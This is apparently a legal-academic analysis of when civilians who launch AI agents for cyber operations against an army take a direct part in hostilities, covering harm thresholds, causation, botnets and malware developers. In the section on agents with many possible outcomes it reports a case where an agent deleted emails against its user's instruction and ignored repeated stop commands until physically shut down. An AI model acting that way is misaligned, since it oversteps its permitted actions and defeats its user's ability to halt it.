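A DDoS operation against a bank usually falls short of the threshold of harm too, because it does not normally affect military operations and is unlikely to kill, injure or destroy. Greipl and colleagues doubt that DDoS operations against civilian infrastructure, administration or companies cause the necessary kind of harm. If the website recovers by itself once the traffic stops, the operation might not count as an attack even under France's broad definition, though Costa Rica's definition could include it. If the bank also paid the army's suppliers, the outage might harm the military, but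 the causal link could be too weak.

Intrusion into a military network is the easiest of the three to classify. An intruder who finds out where troops are has harmed military operations, even without changing any files. But Melzer says only that such interference "could" be enough, and an intruder who finds only information of no military use has probably not met the threshold.

### When an agent makes harm likely

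The Lieber Institute's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025) reports an expert panel's view that an operation's consequences decide whether it is an attack, so the use of AI may be irrelevant to that question. It may also be irrelevant to whether the harm is of the kind the threshold requires. A broken radio link hampers an army equally whether a person or an AI agent broke it, but AI can change how likely that harm is.

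Under the Guidance, the threshold depends on the harm that one may reasonably expect from the act in the circumstances. An operation can therefore meet it even if it fails, and one that succeeds only by an unlikely accident may not. The standard is objective, so launching a useless agent does not meet the threshold, even if the user believes it will cripple an army.

Suppose an amateur wants to disrupt a military logistics system. The chance of success is 1 in 50 without help and 1 in 2 with an AI agent. The amateur has the same target and motive in both cases, and may even do less work with the agent. The unaided attempt probably falls short of the threshold, because it would be strange to say you expect a result that happens once in 50 attempts. The attempt with the agent probably meets it, because a commander who learned of an even chance of disruption would prepare for it.

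A better tool can change an amateur's legal position, as better weapons always have. Someone who throws a stone at a tank may have the same aim as someone who fires a rocket at it, but only the rocket is likely to do any damage. As AI agents improve, more civilians can therefore meet the harm threshold without becoming more skilled or more determined.

The Guidance gives no percentage, and the cut-off could be lower than this example assumes. In defining an attack, Israel describes reasonably expected consequences as those anticipated with "some likelihood of occurrence". A 1 in 50 chance might satisfy that wording, but CCDCOE warns against assuming that foreseeability means the same thing in different rules of IHL. A very low cut-off would be especially harsh where the harm is military, since a civilian could then lose protection for an operation that had little chance of causing even a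 minor disruption.

A bad marksman who fires at soldiers is surely taking part in hostilities, even with a 1 in 50 chance of hitting anyone, because bullets that miss still force soldiers to take cover. Some harm to their operations is therefore almost certain. A failed attempt to enter a network often has no such effect, so the marksman example doesn't show that a cyber operation with an equally small chance of success also counts as taking part.

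An agent can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 50 chance of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which passes one half at the 35th attempt. A person might give up long before then, but an agent might make 35 attempts in an afternoon. The user makes only one decision, to launch the agent, so it makes sense to assess the likely results of the whole run. The true chance would often be lower, because a defence that stops the first attempt may stop the others too.

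In practice nobody will know the odds this precisely. An agent's success rate on test problems is weak evidence of its chances against a particular army's network. The odds also depend heavily on how well the target is defended.

### Agents with many possible outcomes

An agent given only an objective could act in many ways, including some its user has ruled out. Saito and colleagues describe a February 2026 case in which a user told an agent to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act on its own. The agent lost that restriction when its software condensed the earlier part of the session. It began deleting emails and kept deleting them despite repeated commands to stop, until the user physically shut it down. In a report cited by Just Security, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warns that operators may also lose control of highly autonomous cyber agents, for instance through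 failures among agents working together.

Harm can be likely despite this unpredictability. Suppose an army draws fuel from ten depots, and an agent that will stop after its first success has a 1 in 20 chance of disrupting each one. No particular depot is likely to fail, but the chance that one of them will is ten times 1 in 20, or 1 in 2. The combined chance matters because the threshold concerns a kind of harm, not a named target. Someone who lays a mine on a military road can likewise meet the threshold without knowing which vehicle will hit the mine.

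Only outcomes that would meet the threshold by themselves count toward the total, so a 1 in 3 chance that the agent also takes a shop's website offline adds nothing. A 1 in 200 chance of a fatal fire counts, but it does not make death likely. If a user asks for help with an inbox and the agent breaks into an army's network, the user has not met the threshold, because nobody could reasonably have expected that harm.

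The panel led by the Lieber Institute also concluded that people who use AI in cyber operations must think earlier and more carefully about machine error. The panel was mainly discussing states, but the point also applies to civilians. If a type of AI agent is known to stray from its instructions in a particular way, the harm that may reasonably be expected from launching it includes harm from that error.

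### The brigade's fuel and the hospital's generators

For the programmer, likelihood should be assessed as of Monday at 09:00, when the agent starts. The failure on Thursday is evidence of what the agent could do, but it does not prove that success was likely. Suppose the agent had the same even chance of disrupting one of State B's ten depots.

On that assumption, the launch meets the threshold. Supplying fuel is part of an army's logistics, and a brigade that gets its fuel late is less able to move and fight. Nine hours is long enough, since Melzer requires no particular degree of military harm. Whether a civilian company runs the depot doesn't matter, because the relevant harm is to the army. The launch would have met the threshold even if the agent had run until Friday and achieved nothing. It probably would not have met it if the chance of success had been only 1 in 50.

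The hospital falls under the civilian branch, where interrupting fuel deliveries is not enough unless it is likely to cause death, injury or destruction. Generators that run out of fuel are not destroyed, so the operation would have to be likely to kill or injure patients. If the agent has a 1 in 2 chance of disrupting a depot, 1 in 5 depots supplies a hospital, and there is a 1 in 10 chance that such a disruption outlasts the hospital's reserves and injures a patient, the overall chance is 1 in 100, which is too low to call the injury likely.

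The answer could be different if the war had already cut off mains power and hospitals across State B were running on generators with only a few hours of fuel. Nothing in the case suggests this, so the programmer meets the threshold only through the delay to the brigade's fuel. The programmer may still be liable for what happens to the hospital, because IHL specially protects medical facilities, even from operations that are not attacks.

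## How close the link to the harm must be when people carry out the steps

A farmer who feeds soldiers, a chemist who develops an explosive and a gunner who fires a shell all help to harm the enemy, but only the gunner takes a direct part in hostilities. The Interpretive Guidance distinguishes them by its second criterion, direct causation. Melzer rejects looser standards, such as "materially facilitating harm", because they would cover the entire war effort and expose much of the population to attack.

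### One causal step

Under the Guidance's main standard, the act must cause the harm in one step. Capacity-building, or work that only builds or maintains a party's ability to fight, does not meet this standard. Melzer's examples include designing and producing weapons, recruiting soldiers, and supplying an army with electricity, fuel or financial services. Economic sanctions and depriving a party of its financial assets can also hurt an army badly, but the harm is indirect. The harm from a DDoS operation that stops a bank from paying an army's suppliers is probably indirect too, because the army suffers only if the suppliers then withhold deliveries.

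The table gives four pairs of examples from the Guidance. In each pair, people do similar work with different legal results.

| Activity | Direct participation | Indirect participation |
|---|---|---|
| Roadside bombs | Planting or detonating the bomb | Buying the parts, or assembling and storing the bomb in a workshop |
| Ammunition | Driving it to an active firing position at the front | Driving it from a factory to a port, for shipping to a storehouse in the conflict zone |
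| Training | Preparing people for a predetermined hostile act | Training recruits in general |
| Aircraft bombs | Loading them for an attack the next day, even if the target is still open | Moving them to a storehouse for unspecified future use |

Whether an act is indispensable does not determine whether it is direct. An army cannot fight without food and ammunition, yet neither the cook nor the munitions worker directly harms the enemy. One of several lookouts at an ambush, however, takes a direct part even if the others could have managed without him. Lawyers often test causation by asking whether the harm would have happened "but for" the act. That test gives the wrong result in these cases, because it would class the cook as a direct participant but not the lookout.

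An unbroken causal chain is not enough to make the harm direct. If one person assembles a bomb, another collects it and a third plants it, and it then kills a soldier, Melzer treats only the planting and detonation as causing the death directly. The Guidance does not define a "step". One reading that fits the weapons examples is that a contribution causes harm directly when nobody else on the attacker's side still has to decide to use it. A pressure-activated bomb needs no further decision once it is planted, whereas a bomb in a workshop harms nobody until someone decides to plant it. This reading does not explain why sanctions are indirect, because their effect on the army depends on a decision by the other side about how to spend the money it has left.

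An act can cause harm directly even when the harm happens far away or much later. Laying a mine causes harm directly even if the mine explodes long afterwards, and so does operating a drone far from its target. Melzer says the same of computer network attacks. Closeness in time or place may be a sign that an act causes harm directly, but it is not enough to make the act direct. A cook who prepares meals beside soldiers during a battle is close to the harm in both time and place, but causes it only indirectly.

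This also explains why the two ammunition drivers are treated differently. The one who supplies an active firing position is taking part in combat already under way, while the one who drives to the port is not helping with any specific operation, because nobody yet knows where the ammunition will be used. The enemy may still attack the second driver's truck, which is a military objective, but must count the driver as a civilian when weighing the likely deaths against the military gain.

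### When several people share an operation

Modern operations often divide the work so finely that few participants would meet the one-step standard alone. In Melzer's example of a drone attack, some people fly the aircraft remotely, others mark the target with a laser, collect data, control the missiles or relay orders by radio, and a commander oversees them all. Only a few of these jobs would directly cause the harm on their own, but everyone in the group takes a direct part in hostilities.

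Under the Guidance's second route to direct causation, an act qualifies if it is an integral part of a concrete and coordinated tactical operation that directly causes the harm. Examples include identifying targets, analysing tactical intelligence and sending it to the attacking forces, and instructing troops for a specific operation. The word "concrete" keeps this route from covering everyone who helps an army. A radio operator who relays the order to fire is part of a particular attack, but a technician who repairs radios for unspecified future operations is not.

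Melzer treats preparation similarly. Gathering intelligence, equipping fighters or transporting them can be an integral part of a specific hostile act, even if that act happens later and far away, but preparing a general campaign of unspecified operations is not enough.

### Schmitt's critique and Melzer's reply

Schmitt (2010), in *Deconstructing Direct Participation in Hostilities*, argues that nobody can apply the one-step standard literally. A civilian who gathers tactical intelligence on the battlefield undeniably takes a direct part, yet analysts may have to combine that intelligence with other reports, interpret it and pass it to the troops before it affects the fighting. Schmitt adds that the Guidance gives no legal justification for the standard, and that the Guidance's need for a second route shows how weak the first is.

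Schmitt would ask only whether the act was an integral part of an operation, regardless of how many people carried out the operation. An act many steps removed from the harm could then qualify as direct participation, such as buying materials for a suicide vest for use in a predetermined attack.

The two lawyers disagree most sharply about people who make roadside bombs. Schmitt writes that few states would hesitate to attack a bomb-maker at work. Insurgents plant these bombs in secret, so attacking the workshop may be the only way to stop them. Nearly all the experts at the ICRC's meetings who had military experience or served governments involved in combat shared his view, but the group as a whole remained divided. Schmitt would still protect a worker in a distant ammunition factory who does not know where, when or how the ammunition will be used.

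Schmitt also objects that the Guidance counts only harm to the enemy and ignores benefits to one's own side. Repairing a damaged runway at a forward airfield, for example, strengthens one side more than it tangibly weakens the other. Schmitt would count capacity-building as direct participation if it is linked to specific operations, or types of operation, that are relatively imminent. An instructor who shows a suicide bomber how to use an explosive vest would therefore take a direct part even without knowing the target, because bombers receive that instruction shortly before an attack.

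Bosch (2014), in *The International Humanitarian Law Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, reports Melzer's reply that weakening the requirement of harm would remove protection from a wide range of support personnel and undermine the distinction between direct participation and general involvement in the war effort. Melzer defended the Guidance as a balance between opposing demands. Some critics thought it too narrow, while others thought it gave attackers too much freedom because it could permit strikes on civilians who posed no immediate threat.

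This reply works well against the idea that supporting a type of operation counts as direct participation. An air force at war may bomb targets every day, so its next airstrike is always imminent. Under that idea, everyone who fuels the aircraft, feeds the crews or repairs the runway could become a target.

The reply is less convincing on bomb-makers. If loading an aircraft for tomorrow's attack is direct participation, assembling a bomb for tomorrow's ambush seems to be too. The Guidance's rule on preparation could cover that bomb-maker, and a footnote records that the experts disagreed on this point. Much of the practical dispute is therefore about people who make bombs that nobody has yet assigned to an attack.

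In a companion article, *The Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, Schmitt warned that no state likely to fight a war would accept rules that seriously endangered its military success. Some states have since accepted the Guidance's criteria. Mačák lists Colombia, Denmark, France and Germany. Other states use different tests or do not examine the question in their manuals.

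### The Israeli and American approaches

The Israeli Supreme Court ruled on direct participation in December 2006, while the ICRC's meetings were still under way. The Public Committee against Torture in Israel, a human rights organisation, had challenged the state's policy of killing suspected militants. The court held that a person takes a direct part by driving ammunition to the place where fighters will use it, or by ordering others to carry out hostile acts. Schmitt agrees with the ruling on orders, and the result is similar under the Guidance, which treats the commander of a drone attack as a participant.

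Voluntary human shields are civilians who choose to stand near a military target to protect it. Melzer says that they may directly harm an army if they physically block its path, for example by shielding fighters during a street battle. If they stand on a building's roof to deter an airstrike, the obstacle is usually a legal one, because the attacker must take their likely deaths into account. Melzer considers any harm to the attacker's operations in that case indirect. The court went further than the Guidance, holding that people who shield fighters of their own free will, out of support for them, take a direct part in hostilities. Schmitt also rejects Melzer's distinction, pointing out that soldiers can remove people from a bridge, whereas enough shields on a roof could make an attack unlawful.

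The court cited Schmitt's view that uncertain cases should count as direct participation, since this gives civilians a reason to keep away from the fighting. Melzer instead presumes that the person is protected. Schmitt's incentive works only if civilians know which activities are uncertain. A contractor at an airbase may know this, but someone who opens a phone app at home probably does not. Melzer's presumption therefore makes more sense for most online volunteers.

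The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* does not use the three criteria. It says that direct participation goes beyond combat to include acts that are an integral part of combat operations. It also includes acts that effectively and substantially contribute to an adversary's ability to conduct or sustain such operations. Commanders and their lawyers weigh several factors together:

- how much harm the act causes, including whether the harm would have happened without it;
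- how closely the act is connected to the fighting, including in time and place;
- whether its purpose is to advance one side's war aims at the other's expense;
- how important it is militarily;
- whether armed forces traditionally do this kind of work.

Under this approach, the fact that an act is indispensable or close to the fighting can count towards direct participation, but neither factor is decisive. The manual classes people as direct participants if they assemble roadside bombs close to where and when fighters will use them. Ordinary workers in munitions factories away from the fighting remain protected under the manual, as they do under the other approaches.

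*Totality of the Circumstances* (2017), an article about the US manual, criticises the Guidance for largely limiting direct participation to the kind of work that combat troops do. An enemy may attack most supply and service personnel in a state's army at any time, but under the Guidance it generally may not attack people who do the same jobs for an armed group. This imbalance is real, but it is a weaker reason to apply a broad test to what unaffiliated civilians do, because no army or group gives them a lasting military role.

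Wallace, Reeves and Powell, whom Mačák cites, argue that the American approach is more practical for cyber operations because it allows each case to be considered separately. That flexibility helps a commander, but a rule would be more useful to a civilian who wants to know in advance whether a task is safe.

### Botnets and DDoS operations

A botnet is a network of computers that an operator can control remotely, often without their owners' knowledge. In wartime, some owners lend their devices willingly. Rodenhäuser writes that adding a device to a botnet for unspecified operations should not count as contributing to a specific coordinated military operation, but adding computing power to a particular DDoS operation against a military objective could.

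France's published position, which CCDCOE reproduces, treats preparing a botnet to launch a DDoS operation as direct participation. The two views are compatible if France means a botnet for an operation already planned. A person who assembles one in case it proves useful is more like a munitions worker. France does not say how definite the plan must be.

Suppose 1,000 volunteers agree to flood the system that State B's army uses to order ammunition. Each volunteer's computer sends 100 requests a second, and the system fails once it receives 60,000 a second. Together the volunteers send 100,000. No volunteer could cause the failure alone, because each supplies only 1/600 of the traffic needed. No single volunteer is necessary either, because the system would still fail if 400 of them dropped out.

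If each volunteer were assessed separately, nobody would have caused the harm. The integral-part route avoids this result by starting with the operation as a whole. The flood of traffic directly disrupts the army's supplies, and the volunteers coordinated their traffic to cause that disruption. Each volunteer is in much the same position as the lookout at the ambush, so all 1,000 probably meet the causation requirement.

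Whether a volunteer joined this particular operation is a better limit than a minimum share of the traffic. A minimum share would let organisers protect everyone by recruiting more people. If 100,000 volunteers each sent one request a second, the army would suffer the same failure although each person had done a hundredth as much. It might still seem harsh to treat 1/600 of the necessary traffic as an "integral part" of an operation. Rodenhäuser says that lawyers should understand the term narrowly, and Schmitt would exclude trivial acts that are too remote from the hostilities.

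If 1,000 people happened to overload the system on the same day without a common plan, none of them would meet the test, because there would be no coordinated operation for them to be part of. In practice, a group such as the IT Army of Ukraine coordinates its volunteers by giving them a target or a shared tool. The administrators who choose a military target and set the time have an even clearer part in the operation than the volunteers do.

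Mačák notes that the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* describes DDoS operations against an enemy's external military systems as an unambiguous example of direct participation. Mačák also finds causation easier to establish for people who launch offensive operations than for those who supply information.

### Reporting troop positions through an app

Governments can add a reporting function to a phone app that people already use for public services, so that users can send photographs and locations of enemy troops, vehicles or aircraft. The report itself does not harm the enemy, because the armed forces must first act on it. Sending a report can therefore be direct participation only if it is an integral part of a coordinated operation.

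Mačák considers this exceptional. Sending exact coordinates for an attack on a specific military objective could count as direct participation, but answering a general question about enemy movements would not, even if the answer had military value. The ICRC's experts generally agreed that civilians do not participate directly merely by answering questions from passing soldiers, and using a phone should not change that. The experts also considered a woman who repeatedly looked into a building where troops were sheltering so that she could show the attackers their position. They thought that whether she was participating directly depended on how important her information was to carrying out that specific operation.

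The Hague Rules of Air Warfare, which experts drafted in 1923, already made this distinction. They counted transmitting military information for a belligerent's immediate use as part of "hostilities". Germany's 2021 position likewise refers to sending tactical targeting information for an attack.

The *Tallinn Manual* takes a broader view and lists gathering information on enemy operations by cyber means and passing it to one's own armed forces as another unambiguous example of direct participation. Mačák thinks this goes too far, because displaced people could lose their protection by telling officials where they had seen enemy troops, and an air traffic controller could lose it by reporting approaching military aircraft. This objection is persuasive, because a civilian should be able to describe what is happening nearby without becoming a target.

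Some reports are hard to classify even under the narrower view. Suppose two people in State A see the same State B drone and tap the same button. An air-defence crew immediately uses one report to aim at the drone, while the other goes into a database for later analysis. Only the first has a close link to a specific military action, but neither user can see what the armed forces do with the information. It is fairer to judge users by what a person could reasonably expect the app to do with a report. If the app openly sends sightings straight to air-defence crews so that they can shoot, its users are much closer to direct participation than if it collects general reports or warns residents to take shelter.

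### Defending a military network

Much defensive work is capacity-building, which does not meet the causation requirement. Mačák puts training military cyber staff, strengthening existing defences and developing general cyber tools for military use in this category. Restoring a system after an enemy operation has ended also does not meet the requirement. A "hack-back", a counter-operation against the source of an enemy's cyber operation, can meet it by directly harming that operation.

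A minority of the *Tallinn Manual* experts would also have counted people who maintain passive defences for military systems as direct participants, because strengthening one side makes the other relatively weaker. Mačák replies that munitions workers strengthen their side too, yet lawyers generally agree that they do not participate directly. Schmitt's approach could include some network defenders, but only if their work was linked to a specific or fairly imminent operation. He also gives the example of someone who builds defensive positions at a base that the enemy is certain to attack, which resembles strengthening a headquarters' network hours before an expected assault.

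It is less clear whether blocking an enemy intrusion in progress counts as direct participation. The defender does not touch the enemy's computers, but directly stops a military operation. The closest example in the Guidance may be clearing mines the enemy has laid, which Melzer accepts as military harm although it destroys only the enemy's means of causing harm. By analogy, a civilian who removes an active enemy program from an army's command system could be taking a direct part. A technician who installs routine updates on the same system is not taking a direct part, because the updates do not counter any particular operation.

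### People who make the tools

A tool can be essential to a cyber operation without its maker taking a direct part in hostilities. Rodenhäuser compares people who develop digital tools for a party to the conflict with workers who manufacture weapons. Their work is normally indirect, but developing malware (harmful software) so that a party can exploit a specific weakness in an enemy's system could be an integral part of an operation. France similarly counts developing software "specifically intended for the perpetration of a hostile act" as direct participation.

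A munitions worker makes shells that soldiers can fire at many targets, but some malware works against only one system. Such malware is itself evidence of a link to a particular operation, although its maker may have built it long before anyone decided to use it.

The *Tallinn Manual* experts agreed that designing malware to exploit particular weaknesses in a target is direct participation if it makes a specific attack possible. They also agreed that designing malware and making it openly available online is not direct participation, even if someone in the conflict later uses it. They disagreed about whether a person participates directly by developing malware and supplying it to people who will clearly use it in attacks, if the supplier does not know the precise target.

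The Guidance offers some support to each side of that split. Ammunition makers also know that soldiers will probably fire their products at someone, but this general knowledge does not make their work direct participation. A person who loads an aircraft for tomorrow's attack does take a direct part, even if nobody has chosen the target, because the aircraft already has a mission. Someone who supplies malware to a team about to begin an operation is therefore probably a direct participant, even without being told the target, but someone who supplies it for a military stockpile probably is not. Schmitt's broader test might also include the stockpile's supplier if the force was likely to use that type of malware soon.

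### A developer's own staff

The staff of an AI company that sells a general-purpose agent have a stronger claim to protection than munitions workers, who make a product for war, because most of the company's customers may use the agent for ordinary office work. Engineers who train the model, sales staff and safety researchers do not take a direct part in hostilities merely because some customer uses the agent against an army. Knowing that this sometimes happens does not make their work part of a concrete operation. Technicians who keep the company's servers running are also normally protected, since the *Tallinn Manual* does not count general maintenance of computer equipment as direct participation, even if someone later uses the equipment in hostilities.

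Individual employees can have a much closer link to the harm. An engineer who adapts an agent to disrupt a particular enemy command system for an army's imminent operation is probably performing an integral part of that operation. So is one who stays on a call with the operators to fix the agent during the attack. The Israeli court's judgment also supports this conclusion, because it counted people who service weapons as direct participants, however far they are from the battlefield. But an employee who gives soldiers general instruction in using the same agent is providing ordinary training, even if the soldiers later use it in combat.

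Some of the ICRC's experts doubted whether scientists could always keep their protection. According to Melzer, they had in mind extreme cases in which one person's expertise might decide a war, such as those of nuclear weapons experts in the Second World War. A government might make the same argument about a leading AI researcher, but this would be a poor reason to abandon the causation test, which depends on how close the work is to the harm rather than on its value. The US approach gives more weight to military importance, so the researcher's position would be less secure under it.

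A workplace may lose its protection even if its employees keep theirs. Rodenhäuser warns that computers and digital infrastructure that civilian hackers use may become military objectives. An enemy that lawfully attacked a data centre would still have to count the staff inside as civilians, as with the ammunition truck on its way to the port. In the fuel-depot case, the company rented a general service to the programmer and its employees did no work specifically for the operation, so State B must not direct an attack at them.

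### The fuel depot without an AI agent

If the programmer had personally disabled the fuel depot's dispatch system without using an agent, the causation requirement would almost certainly be met. The system's failure would keep the trucks from leaving on time, which would delay the brigade's fuel, and nobody else would have to make a decision for the harm to occur. Rodenhäuser gives the similar example of a lone hacker who causes material damage by breaking into an industrial control system.

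The link would be weaker if the depot supplied only civilian filling stations and State B then chose to give them some of the brigade's fuel. The brigade would run short because of State B's decision, much as an army may run short after economic sanctions.

If three people had divided the work, so that one chose the depot, another wrote software to disrupt its dispatch system and a third ran the software, each would have performed an integral part of one concrete operation. Someone who had taught them programming years earlier would only have helped them acquire the ability to carry it out.

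Finally, suppose the programmer had asked a skilled friend to disrupt the army's fuel and let the friend choose the depot and method. If the friend agreed and went ahead, the programmer probably took a direct part by initiating the operation. The Israeli court's ruling on people who order hostile acts supports this, and the loaded aircraft example suggests that the target need not be chosen in advance. But if the programmer had only posted online that somebody should do something about State B's fuel, there would have been no concrete operation to join. The post would have been closer to propaganda, even if a stranger later read it and attacked a depot.

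## How close the link is when an AI agent chooses the steps

A programmer who gets a skilled friend to disrupt an army's fuel supply probably takes a direct part in hostilities, but this is less certain if an AI agent does the work instead. Saito and colleagues argue that the Guidance treats the user of such an agent like a weapons producer, who keeps a civilian's protection from attack. They are unhappy with this result because they think the test then fails to cover the kind of person it was designed to cover. If they are right, civilians who want to harm an army without becoming targets have a reason to leave as much of the work as possible to the software.

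### Why a launch might count as indirect

Saito and colleagues describe three scenarios. Two raise no difficulty, because the volunteer still makes each decision that leads to the harm, either running an AI-drafted tool by hand or approving an agent's steps one at a time. In the third, a volunteer tells a team of AI agents to break into the network of a Russian military logistics provider, sets some parameters and leaves. One agent plans the work and assigns tasks to the others. If the network fails hours or days later, no human has decided anything since the launch. Saito and colleagues assume the operation meets the other two criteria, so only causation is in doubt.

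Saito and colleagues count many steps between this launch and the harm, so the launch fails the one-step standard. In their view, the problem is who makes the operative decisions, those about what harm to cause and how, rather than delay or chance. A mine also explodes later and hits whoever comes along, but the person who lays it makes those decisions in advance. The same is true of someone who releases a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer by fixed rules. An AI agent, however, chooses its methods and timing after the user has left, using information it has gathered itself.

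Saito and colleagues call people endogenous if they are inside the process that produces the operative decisions, and exogenous if they are outside it. People who pull a trigger, lay a mine or work in a drone team are endogenous, while those who finance a war, transport weapons or assemble bomb parts are exogenous because other people decide how to harm the enemy. The agent's user is also exogenous, although in this case software makes the decisions.

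Saito and colleagues see two obstacles to using the integral-part route instead. First, the route connects the acts of several people, but no one else is involved after the launch, and the Guidance has no way to treat software as a fellow participant. Schmitt's broader version does not help, because it also assumes that other people carry out the attack. Second, the operation is not concrete enough when the user acts. A drone strike has a target, a time and assigned roles before anyone takes part, whereas the agent's operation takes shape only as it runs.

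Because neither route applies, launching the system counts by default as indirect participation, like weapons production, scientific research and finance. Saito and colleagues consider this classification correct on its face but contrary to the test's purpose, since the user directed the system at a defined military target. They add that the rule on how long direct participation lasts then has no act to apply to.

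### Five levels of specification

The obstacle about concreteness depends on how much the user settled before leaving. Saito and colleagues divide instructions into five specification levels:

1. The user names the target, the method and every step, and the agent carries out the plan.
2. The user names the target and the general type of method, and the agent chooses the technique.
3. The user names the target, and the agent chooses the method.
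4. The user names a class of targets or a scope, such as one military installation, and the agent chooses targets within it.
5. The user states only an objective, and the agent chooses the targets, methods and execution.

The level describes the user's instruction, not the agent's abilities, so the same agent can work at any level. Approving steps does not change the level, because it happens after the launch. Saito and colleagues place the volunteer who drafts a tool at Level 1, the one who approves each step at Level 3 or 4, and the one who leaves at Level 5. They see no difficulty in classifying launches at Levels 1 and 2. They think existing concepts can deal with Levels 3 and 4, which are more contestable, but the test fails at Level 5.

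The paper's third scenario is a doubtful example of Level 5. The volunteer names the organisation to attack, which looks like setting a scope, and that would make this Level 4. But the paper's general example of Level 5 also names a target, an enemy logistics network, so the boundary between the levels seems to depend on how much the named target contains. If State B's army had only one fuel depot, telling an agent to disrupt the army's fuel would leave the agent about as much choice as telling it to disrupt that depot, yet a user's legal position should not depend on how many depots the enemy has.

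Saito and colleagues also use the scale's name, goal-specification granularity, in opposite senses. They define high granularity as the user having fixed the operative decisions, as at Level 1. Later they write that the third scenario, in which the user fixed only the objective, has the highest granularity. Using the numbered levels avoids this confusion.

A more serious difficulty is that the argument about operative decisions also applies at Level 3, where the user names the target but the agent still chooses the method and timing and decides how to respond to defences. According to the argument, such choices stop a launch from causing harm in one step. The integral-part route cannot help at Level 3 either, since there is still only one person involved. So if existing concepts can deal with Level 3, an agent's choice of method cannot be enough to break the causal link. The link would have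 to break because the agent also chooses the target, but loading an aircraft for the next day's attack is direct participation even if nobody has yet chosen the target.

### What counts as a step

Much of the disagreement arises because the word "step" is undefined. If every event counted, hardly any act would cause harm in one step, since even a rifle shot involves a trigger, a firing pin, a burning charge and a moving bullet. Saito and colleagues count each operative decision that the user has not already fixed, whether a person or a machine makes it. The alternative is to count only decisions by other people on the attacker's side. Launching an agent that will act without further approval would then be as direct as planting a bomb.

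The ICRC's Guidance better fits the reading based on human decisions. It contrasts hostilities, which are designed to bring about harm, with capacity-building. Telling an agent to cut off an army's fuel is designed to bring about harm. The experts at the ICRC's meetings also stressed that direct participation is different from preparing or enabling someone else to participate directly. The user of an agent has not enabled someone else, because no other person is carrying out the operation.

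This evidence is not conclusive, because when the experts met, no software could plan an operation like this one. They may have referred to "someone else" only because people were then the only possible decision-makers. Even if the rule's real purpose is to pick out whoever decides on the harm, as a defender of Saito and colleagues could say, the programmer made that decision. The programmer chose to disrupt the army's fuel supply and left only the place and the means to the agent.

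### Mines, worms and autonomous weapons

Unlike a mine, an AI agent can change its plan, but a person who lays a mine also leaves open who will be hit and when. According to a Lieber Institute post, experts at a November 2025 workshop compared the user of an AI cyber tool to a civilian who lays an improvised bomb. They were discussing when participation ends, not what causes the harm. Still, most thought that participation ends once the user no longer controls or oversees the tool, which makes sense only if using the tool can be participation.

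A worm is more like an agent, because it can spread through networks to computers its user has never heard of. Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, gives the example of Stuxnet, malware reportedly aimed at particular industrial control systems that spread well beyond them. Someone who releases a worm may know exactly how it works but not whom it will harm, while someone who gives an agent a Level 3 instruction knows whom it is meant to harm but not how. If causation is about the link between a person and a particular harm, the agent's user seems at least as closely linked to the harm as the worm's user.

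Saito and colleagues expect this comparison and reply that a worm carries out decisions its user encoded at the moment of release. That is true when the user wrote the worm, but someone who releases another person's worm or plants a factory-made mine encoded nothing. They adopt rules that somebody else wrote, and the law still treats planting the mine as their own act. An agent's user likewise adopts the method of choosing that the developer built into the agent. An agent's behavior is much harder to predict than a mine's, which is a reason to ask what the user could foresee, but it does not show that someone else caused the harm.

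Autonomous weapons are closer still. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI describes them as systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. If a soldier activates such a weapon and it destroys an enemy truck, the soldier has carried out an attack, even though the weapon chose the truck. Otherwise the rules on attacks would bind no one in such a case. The ICRC also insists that humans, not machines, remain legally responsible for decisions to use force.

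A panel led by the Lieber Institute similarly reasoned that, because machines bear no legal liability, a commander who uses an autonomous system must weigh the risks and watch for signs of unintended behavior. The panel thought AI might complicate states' existing obligations without changing how the law applies.

The comparison with soldiers is limited because an enemy may attack a soldier at any time, whether or not the soldier's act causes harm in one step. A person can also be legally responsible for harm without having taken a direct part in hostilities. But if a civilian activates an autonomous gun facing an enemy trench and walks away, it would be strange to call the participation indirect just because the gun selected which soldier to shoot. The same reasoning seems to apply if the civilian activates software that cuts off an army's fuel supply.

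### Hired hackers

An AI agent can find its own way to a goal, and in that respect it resembles a hired hacker more than a weapon. That resemblance does not make the user's part in hostilities less direct. Someone who hires a hacker to disrupt an army's fuel supply has a role like that of the commander of a drone attack, who takes a direct part.

The user is the only person who decides to cause the harm if the agent is a tool, and is more like a commander if the agent is more like a person. The user keeps their protection only if the agent is treated as independent enough to break the causal link but not independent enough to take orders. Saito and colleagues could answer that a commander's subordinates, unlike software, are people whom the law can classify. That explains why the integral-part route fits badly, but that route is for people who share an operation, and a user who runs the whole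 operation alone shouldn't need it.

An agent might also involve other people without being told to. Suppose it pays a technician to switch off a machine at the depot. The technician's decision then comes between the launch and the harm, so the launch no longer causes the harm in one step. The launch could still be an integral part of the operation, because the user started that operation and set its aim. Saito and colleagues distinguish this from a case in which an AI system persuades someone to cause harm, although nobody sent it to attack anything. That person's own act is then the direct cause, and the doubts are about the person's purpose.

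### Whether the agent itself can participate

Grimal and Pollard (2020), in *“Embodied AI” and the Direct Participation in Hostilities*, ask whether only humans can be civilians. Their example is a robot medic that fires back at someone attacking its patient. They fear that under the Guidance, some civilian objects could be better protected than human combatants. They propose adding a test like Alan Turing's to the assessment of direct participation. A machine passes Turing's test if it converses so well that people take it for a human.

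Grimal and Pollard limit their argument to robots and exclude cyber systems. For an agent on a server, existing law seems adequate. State B does not have to decide whether the agent has "participated" before blocking or disabling it, because the agent has no civilian status to lose. The server is an object, and State B may attack it if it has become a military objective, subject to the usual duties to spare civilians. Calling the agent a participant would add nothing to these rules and could suggest that the agent, rather than the user, was responsible for the launch.

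### When launching an agent is only capacity-building

Saito and colleagues partly answer their own argument when they observe that their third scenario involves configuring a specific operation, which capacity-building does not. This is a good reason not to classify the user in that scenario with weapons producers. A munitions worker makes something that others may later use, but the agent is already in use when it begins its run.

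Launching an agent is sometimes still capacity-building. A civilian might have an agent write general-purpose software for State A's army, train recruits, test State A's own networks for weaknesses, or collect public information about State B's roads for future planning. In each case, someone else must later decide to use the product against State B. The launch may be direct participation if the product is for a particular operation, such as a route map for tonight's raid.

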